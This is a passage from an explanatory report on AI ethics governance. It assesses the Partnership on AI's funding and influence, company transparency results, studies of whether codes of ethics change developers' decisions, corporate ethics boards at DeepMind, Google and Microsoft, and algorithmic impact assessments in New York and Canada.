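| Year | Income ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
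| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

The Partnership took in far more than it spent in its first two years, when it had few staff. It then ran deficits for five consecutive years, which used up $7.3 million, more than half of its savings. Nearly two thirds of its spending in 2024 went on pay.

Companies supplied 80 percent of the Partnership on AI's revenue in 2024, according to its annual report for that year, *Principles to Practice*. The Partnership could not have kept its staff without that money, which came to about $7.2 million. The ban on earmarking stops a company from buying a particular conclusion, but the staff still had good reason not to drive companies away. In 2025 the companies' share fell to 53 percent, and philanthropy provided the other 47 percent, according to the *PAI annual report 2025* (2026).

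### What members did with the guidance

The clearest case of a member adopting the Partnership's guidance concerns data workers, who label images, rate chatbot answers and do similar work to train AI systems. AI companies often hire them through contractors. In 2021 the Partnership published recommendations on how to pay and treat these workers, and DeepMind adopted them in 2022, according to the timeline in Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*. Following such recommendations requires more than signing a principle, because a company has to change how it buys a service. But the timeline doesn't include pay rates or contract terms from before and after DeepMind adopted the recommendations, so it is hard to tell how much the workers gained.

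The Partnership also published norms in 2021 for releasing AI research responsibly. Meta cited them the next year when it released OPT-175B, a large language model. Meta published its engineers' notes on the training and let researchers apply to use the full model. Both steps were consistent with the norms, but Meta's AI researchers already published much of their work and might well have done the same without the norms.

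ABOUT ML, a longer project, asks developers to document how they build and test AI systems. The Partnership tested it with three organisations, none of them founding companies: the UN's humanitarian coordination office, the software company Intuit and a smaller firm, Biologit. Many AI developers now publish "model cards", short documents describing what a model is for and where it fails. This is weak evidence of ABOUT ML's influence, because Google researchers proposed model cards in 2018 and ABOUT ML built on such earlier work. The White House cited the project in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which was itself non-binding.

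Outsiders have made more use of the AI Incident Database, which the Partnership helped to launch in 2020 and which holds more than 1,000 reports of AI failures. Stanford's annual AI Index took its incident counts from the database, with 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to HaystackID's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index highlights rapid growth and widening governance gaps* (2026). (The rise could mean more failures, more reporting or both.)

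*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a study by Pratt and Tanjaya for the Partnership, looked at 12 developers of large AI models in November 2024 and found none that systematically reported incidents to an outside body. Five of the 12 were corporate members of the Partnership. The database has become a standard source for researchers, but those companies do not routinely report their own failures to it.

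### The synthetic media case studies

In 2023 the Partnership published a framework for synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video made or altered with AI. It covers the companies that build the tools, the people who create with them and the platforms that spread the results. Ten organisations supported it at launch.

This time the Partnership required each supporter to write a case study of how it had applied the framework to a real problem. By the end of 2024 there were 16, including one by the Partnership itself and others from Adobe, the BBC, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. The first set dealt with transparency, consent and the difference between harmful and responsible uses. A second set of five dealt with labels and other ways of telling viewers that AI had made or changed what they were looking at. Google's case study came in a final round in 2025.

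When a company describes its labelling policy in public, journalists and campaigners can later check whether it follows that policy. But the company also picks the case and writes the account. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad called the framework "beneficial towards collectively working out ways" to deal with the challenges of AI, which does not show whether OpenAI changed anything. A case study would be much better evidence if it described a specific change, such as a label that a company had planned to leave out but added after reading the framework.

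Later in 2023, the Partnership released guidance on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, on which other companies build products. The advice varies with how capable a model is and how its developer releases it. For the most capable models that outsiders can use only under restrictions, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) includes, as a baseline, experiments to find signs of new kinds of risk. It also recommends that developers publish regular reports on how people use a model after release and contribute anonymised data to shared efforts to track incidents. The Partnership later checked what companies had done about some of these recommendations.

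### Who started C2PA

The Partnership also says on its timeline that conversations between its members at a 2019 meeting inspired the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The coalition develops a widely known open standard for attaching a record of origin and edits to a photo, video or other file, so that a viewer can check, for example, whether a news clip came from the BBC.

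C2PA does not mention the Partnership in its founding press release or in the history on its website. In the press release, C2PA (2021) named six founders (Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic) and traced the coalition to two earlier projects, the Content Authenticity Initiative, led by Adobe, and Project Origin, led by Microsoft and the BBC. The website history describes the same two projects.

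Eric Horvitz's account for Microsoft supports part of the claim. After a conversation about deepfakes at Davos in early 2019, Horvitz sketched a way to authenticate media, and Microsoft researchers turned it into a design. He and his colleagues had got to know people at CBC/Radio-Canada and The New York Times through the Partnership's working group on media, and found that they had similar ideas. Those two organisations then set up Project Origin with Microsoft and the BBC.

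Horvitz chaired the Partnership's board at the time, so he had a reason to mention it. But he names the people involved, and a photograph shows four of them together at a Partnership meeting. The Partnership therefore seems to have helped the founders of one of C2PA's two parent projects meet. It is less clear whether the Partnership inspired the idea, which Horvitz traces to his own sketch after Davos. This may still be the most consequential thing to come out of the Partnership, and it owed more to a working group's contacts than to any published guidance.

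### Access Now and Baidu leave

Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year as a member. Its resignation letter complained that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking. The group "did not find that [the Partnership] influenced or changed the attitude of member companies", or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also thought members disagreed too much for their joint publications to be of much use to it. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership would never support one.

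Access Now was probably right about the ban. The Partnership had opposed the use of risk scores in pretrial detention and early release from prison, but Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition. The complaint about the companies' attitude matters more here because Access Now had spent a year dealing with them inside the Partnership. It is still one group's impression, and Access Now did not tie it to a particular company or decision.

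Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied in an interview with VentureBeat (2020) that changing an industry takes time and that the Partnership had run programmes for only two years. As evidence of progress, she mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a deepfake detection contest that the Partnership oversaw. She also thought the Partnership's work on fairness had influenced how some companies dealt with the subject, but she declined to name them, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

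Lyons's point about time had some merit, since DeepMind adopted the guidance on data workers two years later. But the biggest change in members' conduct in 2020 had little to do with the Partnership. That June, during mass protests in the United States, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would temporarily stop selling facial recognition to police. The Partnership had published a guide explaining the technology but had taken no position on whether anyone should use it. Lyons said it chose its positions case by case, based on where it could have the most impact.

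VentureBeat also named Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch as members in 2020. None of the three is on the partner list for 2025, though this does not mean they left in protest. Other critics, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the AI Now Institute, are still on the list. So is the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers urged it to leave the partnership in 2018.

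Baidu, the Chinese search company, joined in October 2018 as the first Chinese member and left in 2020. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI* reports that the company blamed the membership fee and its own finances, and puts the fee for companies at a few hundred thousand dollars a year. Baidu took in about that much every ten minutes in 2019, when its revenue was $15.4 billion. Outside experts thought tension between the United States and China was the likelier reason. Baidu told reporters that it was discussing a renewal, according to IndiaAI, but it is not on the 2025 list. Its exit shows that a company could leave easily, but it is poor evidence of whether membership changed how companies behaved.

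### The 2026 transparency report

The closest thing to a test of companies' conduct is the Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya published in April 2026. They reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see what 13 model providers had publicly disclosed about their models' effects after release. The 13 were Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*).

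Pratt and Tanjaya looked at four practices: sharing usage information, supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and breaches of the provider's rules, and sharing user feedback. They divided these into 19 processes. To share usage information, for instance, a provider might publish how many people use its model in each country or for each kind of work.

The baseline is their earlier study of 18 processes at 12 model providers. They counted how many of the providers had adopted each process by November 2024. They rated adoption "low" for one to three providers (or if some had adopted the process only partly), "medium" for four to six and "high" for seven or more. They left one process unrated because model providers might not be the right ones to carry it out.

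Of the other 17 processes, three had no adopters, while adoption was low for eight, medium for four and high for two. The two with high adoption were telling people how to send feedback and disclosing resources set aside for work on social effects. Pratt and Tanjaya found significant progress only where companies had a business reason for it, such as collecting feedback that helps train the next model.

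The 2026 report compares "practice leaders" with the rest of the field.

| Practice | Adoption in November 2024 | Leaders' progress, 2025–2026 | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share usage information | 2 processes none, 2 low | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Support research on social effects | 3 low, 1 medium, 1 high | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and policy violations | 1 none, 1 low, 2 medium | Moderate | Limited |
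| Share user feedback | 2 low, 1 medium, 1 high | Moderate | Moderate |

The Partnership's online summary rates the rest of the field "limited" on usage information in one table and "moderate" in another, so both ratings appear here.

The baseline column shows how common each process was, while the later columns show how much providers improved. A provider that started from nothing could make significant progress and still publish little. The 2026 group of companies also added Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek and no longer included BigCode and Inflection. In the baseline study, Pratt and Tanjaya did not score the quality of what they found, so a page of thin statistics could count as much as a detailed analysis.

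By 2026 the public knew more than ever about what people use AI for and how it might affect jobs, but did not know how often it causes harm or how common serious incidents are. Providers reported child sexual abuse material that users had uploaded or generated, but the extent of most other misuse remained unknown. The providers measured environmental effects in different ways, so their results are hard to compare. They had warned of risks to entry-level workers but had published no research on abuse of workers or on how they source labour. Outsiders therefore still could not easily check how AI companies treat data workers, four years after DeepMind adopted the Partnership's guidance on the subject.

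All of this concerns what companies disclose. A provider could publish excellent figures about a harmful product, or run a careful safety programme without telling the public. But disclosure is a form of conduct, and the Partnership asked for it in 2023, so the report measures whether companies did something the Partnership had recommended.

### Did members do better than non-members?

Seven of the 13 providers were on the Partnership's 2025 partner list: the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Partnership's summary does not name the practice leaders or break down the results by membership. It could do so easily, and the answer would be awkward if members turned out to be no better than the rest. In the baseline study, the provider that Pratt and Tanjaya held up as an example on usage information was Anthropic, which is not on the list. (Its chief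 executive, Dario Amodei, sat on the Partnership's board in 2017, when he worked at OpenAI.)

Two other assessments allow a rough comparison. For Stanford's transparency index of December 2025, companies could submit a report on their main model, and the researchers prepared one for each company that did not. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists which companies did so:

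| | Submitted their own report | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Partners (5) | Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI | – |
| Others (8) | AI21 Labs, Writer | Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, xAI |

If the seven companies that submitted reports had been drawn at random from the 13, they would have included all five partners only about 1.6 percent of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but there are several others besides the Partnership's influence. All five partners are big American companies with staff whose job is to deal with researchers and officials. A company willing to answer outsiders' questions is also more likely to join something like the Partnership.

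Taking part in the Partnership also does not make a company transparent. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100. IBM, a founding member of the Partnership, scored 95. Usage and impact, the subjects of the Partnership's own report, were among the areas companies revealed least about.

The grades for information sharing in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) follow a similar pattern. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B- and Meta a D+. Of the six companies outside the Partnership, Anthropic got the highest grade of all, a B+, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai got a D or D-. The three partners averaged 1.87 on the index's overall score and the other six 0.98, or 0.64 without Anthropic. Three of the five companies at the bottom are Chinese and one is French, so the gap may have as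 much to do with where companies are based as with the Partnership. (The Future of Life Institute is itself one of the Partnership's partners.)

So partners are ahead of most of their rivals, but there is little reason to credit the Partnership for it. A before-and-after comparison would help, but the founding companies joined before they had released any models of this kind. A more practical test would be whether members did much better than similar non-members at sharing usage information, which the Partnership had recommended, but no better at things on which it had given no advice. That pattern would be hard to explain by the members' size or general openness.

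Researchers would also have to account for new legal rules, which have given companies other reasons to document their models. The Partnership itself contributed to drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It worries that recent laws and voluntary commitments mostly call for companies to disclose information privately. A company could therefore be telling officials more while adding little to the public record that Pratt and Tanjaya reviewed.

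### The progress tracker

On 6 July 2026, the Partnership on AI (2026) announced a Global AI Progress Hub, an online tracker where organisations will describe their responsible AI work and its results. Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership's chief executive, said that the field "does not lack principles" but does lack proof. The public will get access in spring 2027.

Organisations will choose what to enter in the hub, so it could easily fill up with good news. The announcement named as early contributors BBC StoryWorks, a studio that had already made a branded video series with the Partnership, and the think tank New America, with a series on AI for middle powers. Neither develops AI models. The Partnership also plans an annual report, which its *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) describes as an independent assessment of whether these actions produce real-world results. The Partnership will run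 the hub, and some of its partners are helping to pay for both the hub and the report. A working group that includes people from outside the partner network will guide the report's methods.

The hub could supply the evidence missing for ten years if its entries were specific enough. Google DeepMind could enter the lowest hourly rate its contractors paid data workers in 2021 and the lowest they pay now. OpenAI could name a feature it delayed because of the synthetic media framework, with the date of the decision and the original plan. The annual report would also have to cover companies that enter nothing, since a company that has dropped a commitment is unlikely to report it.

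## Whether engineers and company ethics boards acted on the principles

A company that publishes principles, or joins a body like the Partnership on AI, still has to get its staff to act on the principles it endorses. Early studies found little sign that a code or guideline alone changed what software developers did. More recent studies have found many more people working on "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness, safety, transparency and similar concerns, but they often lack time and authority. Companies also set up ethics boards and committees. Of the three compared here, only Microsoft's led to a written standard that visibly changed products.

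### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018. It intends the code to be a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code affects those decisions.

In one study, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half were told only that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others were told that it was based on the ACM code of ethics, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short stories about dilemmas at work and, for each one, chose between two actions or answered "unsure". Most of the stories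 came from questions that programmers had posted online.

In one vignette, a developer can either download data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics chose the hard drive, as did six of the 56 who did not see it. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 vignettes, for students or professionals.

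But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Where half of the control group chose a given action, the researchers were likely to detect an effect only if the code changed that share by at least about 27 percentage points among professionals, or 35 among students. In a vignette about collecting users' data, 28 percent of the students who saw the code chose a particular action, compared with 44 percent of those who did not, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance. The experiment also measured only what people said they would do, and it compared the code with a general appeal to ethics, because the control group had heard that the company cared about ethics.

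Other researchers soon cited the experiment as evidence that the code has little or no effect on developers' daily work, but the experiment did not measure daily work. Earlier evidence from other fields was mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code of ethics, and two that found no significant effect.

One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to cheat in pollution tests. Nineteen students mentioned recognising the story, and none of them said they would build the cheating software. Students who did not mention the scandal were significantly more willing to build the software. Perhaps students learn more from a memorable scandal than from a code of ethics, but those who follow the news may also differ from their classmates in other ways.

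### What developers said about their work

In a small early study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019), researchers at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI. All six said that taking ethics into account was useful, but that their AI development practices did not do so.

The word "ethics" may have been part of the problem. One chief technology officer avoided the word because everyone understood it differently. When the researchers asked about practical matters, people at all five companies worried about whether developers could understand how their systems worked, and three of the companies had acted on this concern. A developer of medical software said that strict regulation already settled most of these questions, so the team thought about ethics "even less".

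A much larger follow-up, *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020), surveyed 249 people at 211 software companies, of which 111 were Finnish and 53 American. About half of the companies (106) developed AI. About 48 percent of the companies had a plan for what to do if a system behaved unexpectedly, and 51 percent thought that nobody could misuse their system. When asked about legal liability, 39 percent of respondents skipped the question or did not know the answer.

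The researchers concluded that ethics guidelines seemed to have had no notable impact. They inferred this from answers about practice, and did not report asking whether people had read any guidelines. Their main evidence was that AI companies, the guidelines' intended audience, answered much like other software companies. The inference is reasonable but indirect. It was also early, since IEEE had published the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* only the year before.

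*How Do Software Companies Deal with Artificial Intelligence Ethics?* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2022) compared the practices of 39 companies with the seven requirements in the European Commission's 2019 guidelines. It found a notable gap, which was widest for requirements that were new to software development. The companies were not addressing fairness and diversity, or effects on society and the environment.

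*Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88 percent of them released after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 of them. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents, but no principle appeared in all of them, and the writers often meant different things by the same word. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) analysed 200 documents from 37 countries. The two totals do not measure growth precisely, because the second study also included related fields such as data science and robotics.

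### What changed after 2022

The most useful check on these early findings is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in industry. It found that before about 2022, many developers did not think fairness or transparency were relevant to their work. In more recent studies, most recognise these as real concerns, even when someone else is responsible for them. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

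Development practices also changed. Early studies describe developers who discovered bias by accident or tested for it because they personally cared. Since 2023, researchers have found companies with regular procedures for fairness testing and staff whose job titles include responsible AI. Some employees' performance targets now include writing good documentation. Free software for measuring bias, which few developers had heard of before 2022, is now an everyday tool at some companies.

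The "no" that Vakkuri's six interviewees gave in 2019 no longer describes the industry, but the finding that practice falls short of good intentions has held up better. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. A similar number report that even the people assigned to this work often lacked the training for it.

A fairness toolkit may offer a dozen measures of bias. One study found that many practitioners ran every measure without understanding what each one meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. A developer who picks a convenient result can make a biased system appear to have passed a test. In the COMPAS dispute, by contrast, Northpointe and ProPublica knew which measures of fairness they were defending.

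The review has weaknesses. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research. Most of the studies it covers rely on what people told interviewers, and only two included controlled experiments. People may have improved faster at talking about responsible AI than at practicing it. The review also cannot show that the principles of 2016 to 2019 caused the change, because public scandals and new privacy laws came in the same years.

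### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explained why publishing principles might achieve so little. Many AI guidelines resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Mittelstadt argued that such principles work better in medicine because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

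Mittelstadt argues that doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first, an aim they share with the patient, while AI developers answer to an employer whose interests may conflict with those of the people the system affects. Later evidence mostly supports him. In many studies, practitioners met resistance from managers when responsible AI work would cost money or delay a launch. One survey also found that the American public cared more about transparency, accountability and privacy than AI practitioners did. Mittelstadt accepts that hospitals have to control costs too, but he argues that strict regulation protects their patients. His argument about aims therefore depends partly on his argument about law.

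In 2019, AI development had no professional history comparable to medicine's. Medical standards had developed over centuries and changed after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code on human experiments, for instance, followed the crimes of Nazi doctors. This part of the argument has aged most, since companies now have specialists in AI ethics, standard documents and regular tests. But the profession is young and insecure, and Deng and colleagues found that many of its members were burnt out.

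Hospitals use ethics committees, precedents and detailed policies to turn a principle into a decision about one patient. Mittelstadt thought that AI developers had few equivalents that had been shown to work outside universities. IEEE 7000 is one attempt to fill this gap, and there are now many toolkits and checklists. But more than 100 of the studies in the 2026 review found that such aids were too general for the product or the stage of work, and there is still little proof that they lead to better products.

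A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, but a software engineer expelled from the ACM can usually go on working. Mittelstadt cited an analysis of many earlier studies of workplace behaviour, which found that a code had no detectable effect unless it was part of the organisation's culture and somebody enforced it. The ACM experiment fits this finding, because nobody in the imaginary company would have punished a participant for ignoring the code.

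The best support for this last argument comes from privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets authorities impose large fines. Privacy ranked first in all four surveys in the 2026 review that compared practitioners' priorities, and many European practitioners had learned about responsible AI through the regulation. The EU AI Act should extend accountability beyond privacy, although legislators have delayed its main rules for high-risk systems. Even the prospect of a law has helped staff get money and support from their managers.

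Deng and colleagues warn that law can also produce "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and fills in forms but releases the same product. Mittelstadt did not measure how well principles work in medicine, and he admits that they have not been an unqualified success there. His comparison with medicine is most convincing as an explanation of the support that principles need. His proposals include licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with those who build facial recognition for the police.

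### DeepMind's health reviewers

Companies could have provided some of the missing accountability by giving an ethics body real power. Parviainen argues in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics* that such bodies have little influence over company policy. Three well-known ethics bodies differed considerably in their powers and in what happened to them.

DeepMind appointed a panel of independent reviewers for its health business in July 2016. A few months earlier, the press had revealed how many patient records the company was receiving from the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals. The records were for Streams, an app that warned doctors and nurses about patients with signs of kidney injury. Streams did not use AI. Wagner later criticised the project, which involved 1.6 million people's data.

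The reviewers, chaired by the former member of parliament Julian Huppert, could question staff, pay for outside audits and publish their findings, but they could not stop a project. For their first annual report, in July 2017, they had security specialists test DeepMind's systems, and the testers found some minor weaknesses. The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, made a more serious finding the same week, ruling that the Royal Free had broken the law when it shared the records.

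In their second report, in June 2018, the reviewers asked DeepMind to be clearer about its business model and its ties to Google's parent company, Alphabet. That November, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. It also disbanded the panel, saying that a British body did not suit a global business. The panel had been right to question DeepMind's ties to Alphabet publicly, but it had no power over what the company decided. Google said in 2021 that it would retire Streams.

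### Google's advisory council

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles, which included a promise not to build AI for weapons. On 26 March 2019 it announced an outside council of eight people to advise on difficult questions about applying those principles to technologies such as facial recognition. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google did not have to follow its advice.

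More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove one member of the council, Kay Coles James, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. James was the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google cancelled the council, which had never met.

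Employees had far more influence than the council in this period, since their protests preceded the end of both the Pentagon contract and the council. But that influence did not last, and in February 2025 Google removed from its principles the promise about weapons and another about surveillance that violates international norms.

### Microsoft's committee and its standard

Microsoft's Aether committee consisted of the company's own researchers, engineers and lawyers. It advised senior managers, who made the decisions. Eric Horvitz, who helped found it, said in April 2018 that Microsoft had turned down significant sales because of the committee's advice, and had written limits on use into other contracts. Horvitz did not name the customers, so outsiders could not check this.

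In 2019 Microsoft set up an Office of Responsible AI to write and apply company rules, and in June 2022 it published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard. This is an internal rulebook, not a technical standard like those IEEE produces. It divides six principles into goals and lists what a product team must do to meet each goal, such as assessing a system's likely effects on people early in development.

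When it published the standard, Microsoft also announced that it would withdraw features of its facial analysis service meant to infer a person's emotions, gender or age from a photograph. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had a year to stop using the features. The company said that experts did not agree on what emotions are, let alone how to read them from faces.

This is the clearest effect in any of the three cases, because Microsoft removed something customers were using and tied the decision to a published rule. Some of the credit belongs to outside critics such as the AI Now Institute, which had called in 2019 for a ban on using emotion recognition in important decisions. Microsoft also kept the technology for an app that describes the world to blind people, which is at least consistent with judging each use separately.

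| Body | Power | Effect on decisions | End or latest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's health reviewers | Question staff, commission audits, publish reports; no veto | Found security weaknesses; had no power over the move to Google | DeepMind ended the panel after announcing the move in November 2018 |
| Google's advisory council | Advice only | None, as it never met | Cancelled in April 2019, after nine days |
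| Microsoft's Aether committee and Office of Responsible AI | Aether advised managers; the Office applied company rules | Withdrew emotion, gender and age features in 2022 | Standard still in use in Microsoft's June 2025 report on responsible AI |

Parviainen's argument fits the two outside bodies better than Microsoft's. Outsiders could speak more freely, but the company could dismiss them with few consequences. Microsoft's staff had a rulebook and a role in the product release process, but managers could still overrule them or cut their jobs.

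### What became of the responsible AI teams

In March 2023, as Microsoft was rushing to put generative AI into its products, it laid off the rest of its ethics and society team, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. It kept its Office of Responsible AI. The ethics and society team had about 30 people at its peak in 2020 and helped designers apply the company's principles. Members had suggested that Microsoft's new image generator refuse requests that named living artists, but employees told Platformer that the company did not adopt the idea. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

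Twitter dismissed most of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company. A year later, Meta broke up its responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI. A company that breaks up such a team can still have people working on AI ethics in its product teams, where they may be closer to the decisions, but it becomes harder to tell who can object to a launch.

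The 2026 review describes the same insecurity more widely. Responsible AI teams are often badly understaffed and usually work within budgets and deadlines set by the product teams they are checking, so some people had time for only a superficial test of bias. Start-ups rarely have a dedicated team at all. Leading companies increasingly have internal oversight committees, but formal review boards that could bring in outsiders remain rare and often lack clear authority.

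Most of this research concerns older kinds of machine learning. Deng and colleagues point out that researchers have barely studied how staff do this work at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, the companies that build the most capable models. They recommend studying teams over long periods, which would require those companies to give researchers access.

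## What the university centres produced

University centres published papers, trained people and sometimes proposed a rule that a government adopted. They had no products to withdraw and could not pass laws. Their results should be counted separately, because a centre can publish for ten years without changing a decision, and a former student can take its ideas to a company where nobody cites its papers. AI Now and the Harvard and MIT fund mostly studied AI already in use, while Berkeley's centre studied how to keep much more capable machines aligned with what people want.

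### AI Now's impact assessment

AI Now began as a one-day symposium in July 2016. In November 2017 Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker launched it as an institute at New York University. Crawford thought people were treating the use of AI in schools, hospitals and courts as a purely technical problem, so the institute brought in sociologists, lawyers and historians. In its 2017 report, it urged core public agencies to stop using "black box" systems, which outsiders cannot examine.

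*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker, 2018) gave agencies a procedure for opening these systems to scrutiny. Before using a decision system, a public body reviews its likely harms and documents the review. The idea came partly from American environmental law, which requires federal agencies to study how a project will affect the environment. Reisman and colleagues accepted that such studies had not solved environmental problems, but thought the studies had made agencies more sensitive to them.

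Suppose a city's education department wants to buy software that assigns children to schools. The department first publishes its definition of an automated decision system, which should be broad enough to include this software but not a spell-checker. It then tells the public what the software is for and whom it will affect, assesses the likely harm to different groups, and plans how outside researchers will examine the software once it is running. Residents can comment on all of this. If the department ignores a serious problem, they can complain to an oversight body and then go to court. The department might have to repeat the assessment every two years.

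All of this happens before the city commits itself, while the department can still walk away or refuse to sign unless the vendor gives up trade secrecy over its test results. Reisman and colleagues also wanted assessments to cover software that an agency gets free. The data company Palantir had donated its software to the New Orleans police, which made its use less visible to the city council. The mayor's office let the contract lapse after journalists revealed the arrangement.

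The right to challenge an assessment was just as important. Reisman and colleagues warned that without oversight, the assessment could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget".

### New York's task force

In December 2017, before AI Now published the full proposal, the New York City council voted to create a task force on automated decision systems. Council member James Vacca had originally wanted agencies to publish the source code of software they used for policing, penalties and services, but under the final law the task force only had to make recommendations.

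Whittaker sat on the task force, so AI Now had a good opportunity to promote its idea. But the task force got stuck on the first step of AI Now's procedure, because city agencies never gave the members a full list of the systems they used and the members struggled to agree on which systems counted. The task force published general recommendations in November 2019, and AI Now responded the next month with a critical "shadow report".

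A 2022 New York City law requires agencies to report every year on the algorithmic tools they use. It gives residents some of the public notice that AI Now wanted, but no right to comment on a system before an agency buys it.

### How Canada's assessment works

Canada's Treasury Board, which sets administrative policy for other federal departments, issued a binding directive on automated decisions that took effect in April 2019. The *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat) requires a department to complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the results before it puts a system into production. Borthwick (2021), in *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, called the assessment tool the first of its kind in the world.

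The assessment is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to reduce it, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels.

Designing the scoring was the team's greatest challenge, according to Corriveau's *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2018). Corriveau, a government lawyer advising the Treasury Board, thought that neither of the two methods the team had developed was optimal. In the method the government chose, each level covers about 25 percentage points. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the available mitigation points gets 15 percent off its risk score.

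Software that decides benefit claims and scores 58 percent for risk would be at level 3, where a human must make the final decision. The reduction for good safeguards would lower its score to about 49 percent, which is level 2, where the software can decide on its own. The department's safeguards may well justify the reduction, but the department assesses them itself when it fills in the form.

### Whether Canada took the idea from AI Now

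The directive does not credit AI Now, Corriveau doesn't mention it, and the tool's official page credits only "internal and external stakeholders". But some of Corriveau's wording is close to AI Now's. Reisman and colleagues wanted to increase agencies' "capacity to evaluate" their systems and anticipate "due process violations". Corriveau's first goal was to "increase capacity to evaluate" the impact of such systems, including "procedural fairness violations". Both texts also call for external review.

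The dates do not show whether AI Now's proposal influenced the Canadian directive. Université Laval's *L'intelligence artificielle au sein du gouvernement canadien*, which summarises a 2019 paper by Fenwick McKelvey and Margaret MacDonald, traces the directive to a 2017 white paper on digital disruption. Officials then consulted openly, mainly with experts, and had turned their work into an impact assessment by March 2018. AI Now published its full proposal in April, but it had outlined the idea in a blog post in February, which Canadian officials could have read first.

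AI Now and the Canadian team also shared an older source, the privacy and environmental impact assessments that governments, including Canada's, had used for years. AI Now probably influenced the Canadian version, given the similar wording and the timing, but the scored questionnaire was a Canadian design. The Canadian team worked in the open, so researchers could compare its early drafts with AI Now's February post to see which passages changed after the post appeared.

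The two procedures differ most in what they let the public do:

| Step | AI Now's proposal | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Agency studies harms to affected communities | Department answers a scored questionnaire |
| Publication | Before the agency acquires the system | Before the system goes into production |
| Public comment | Required | Not required |
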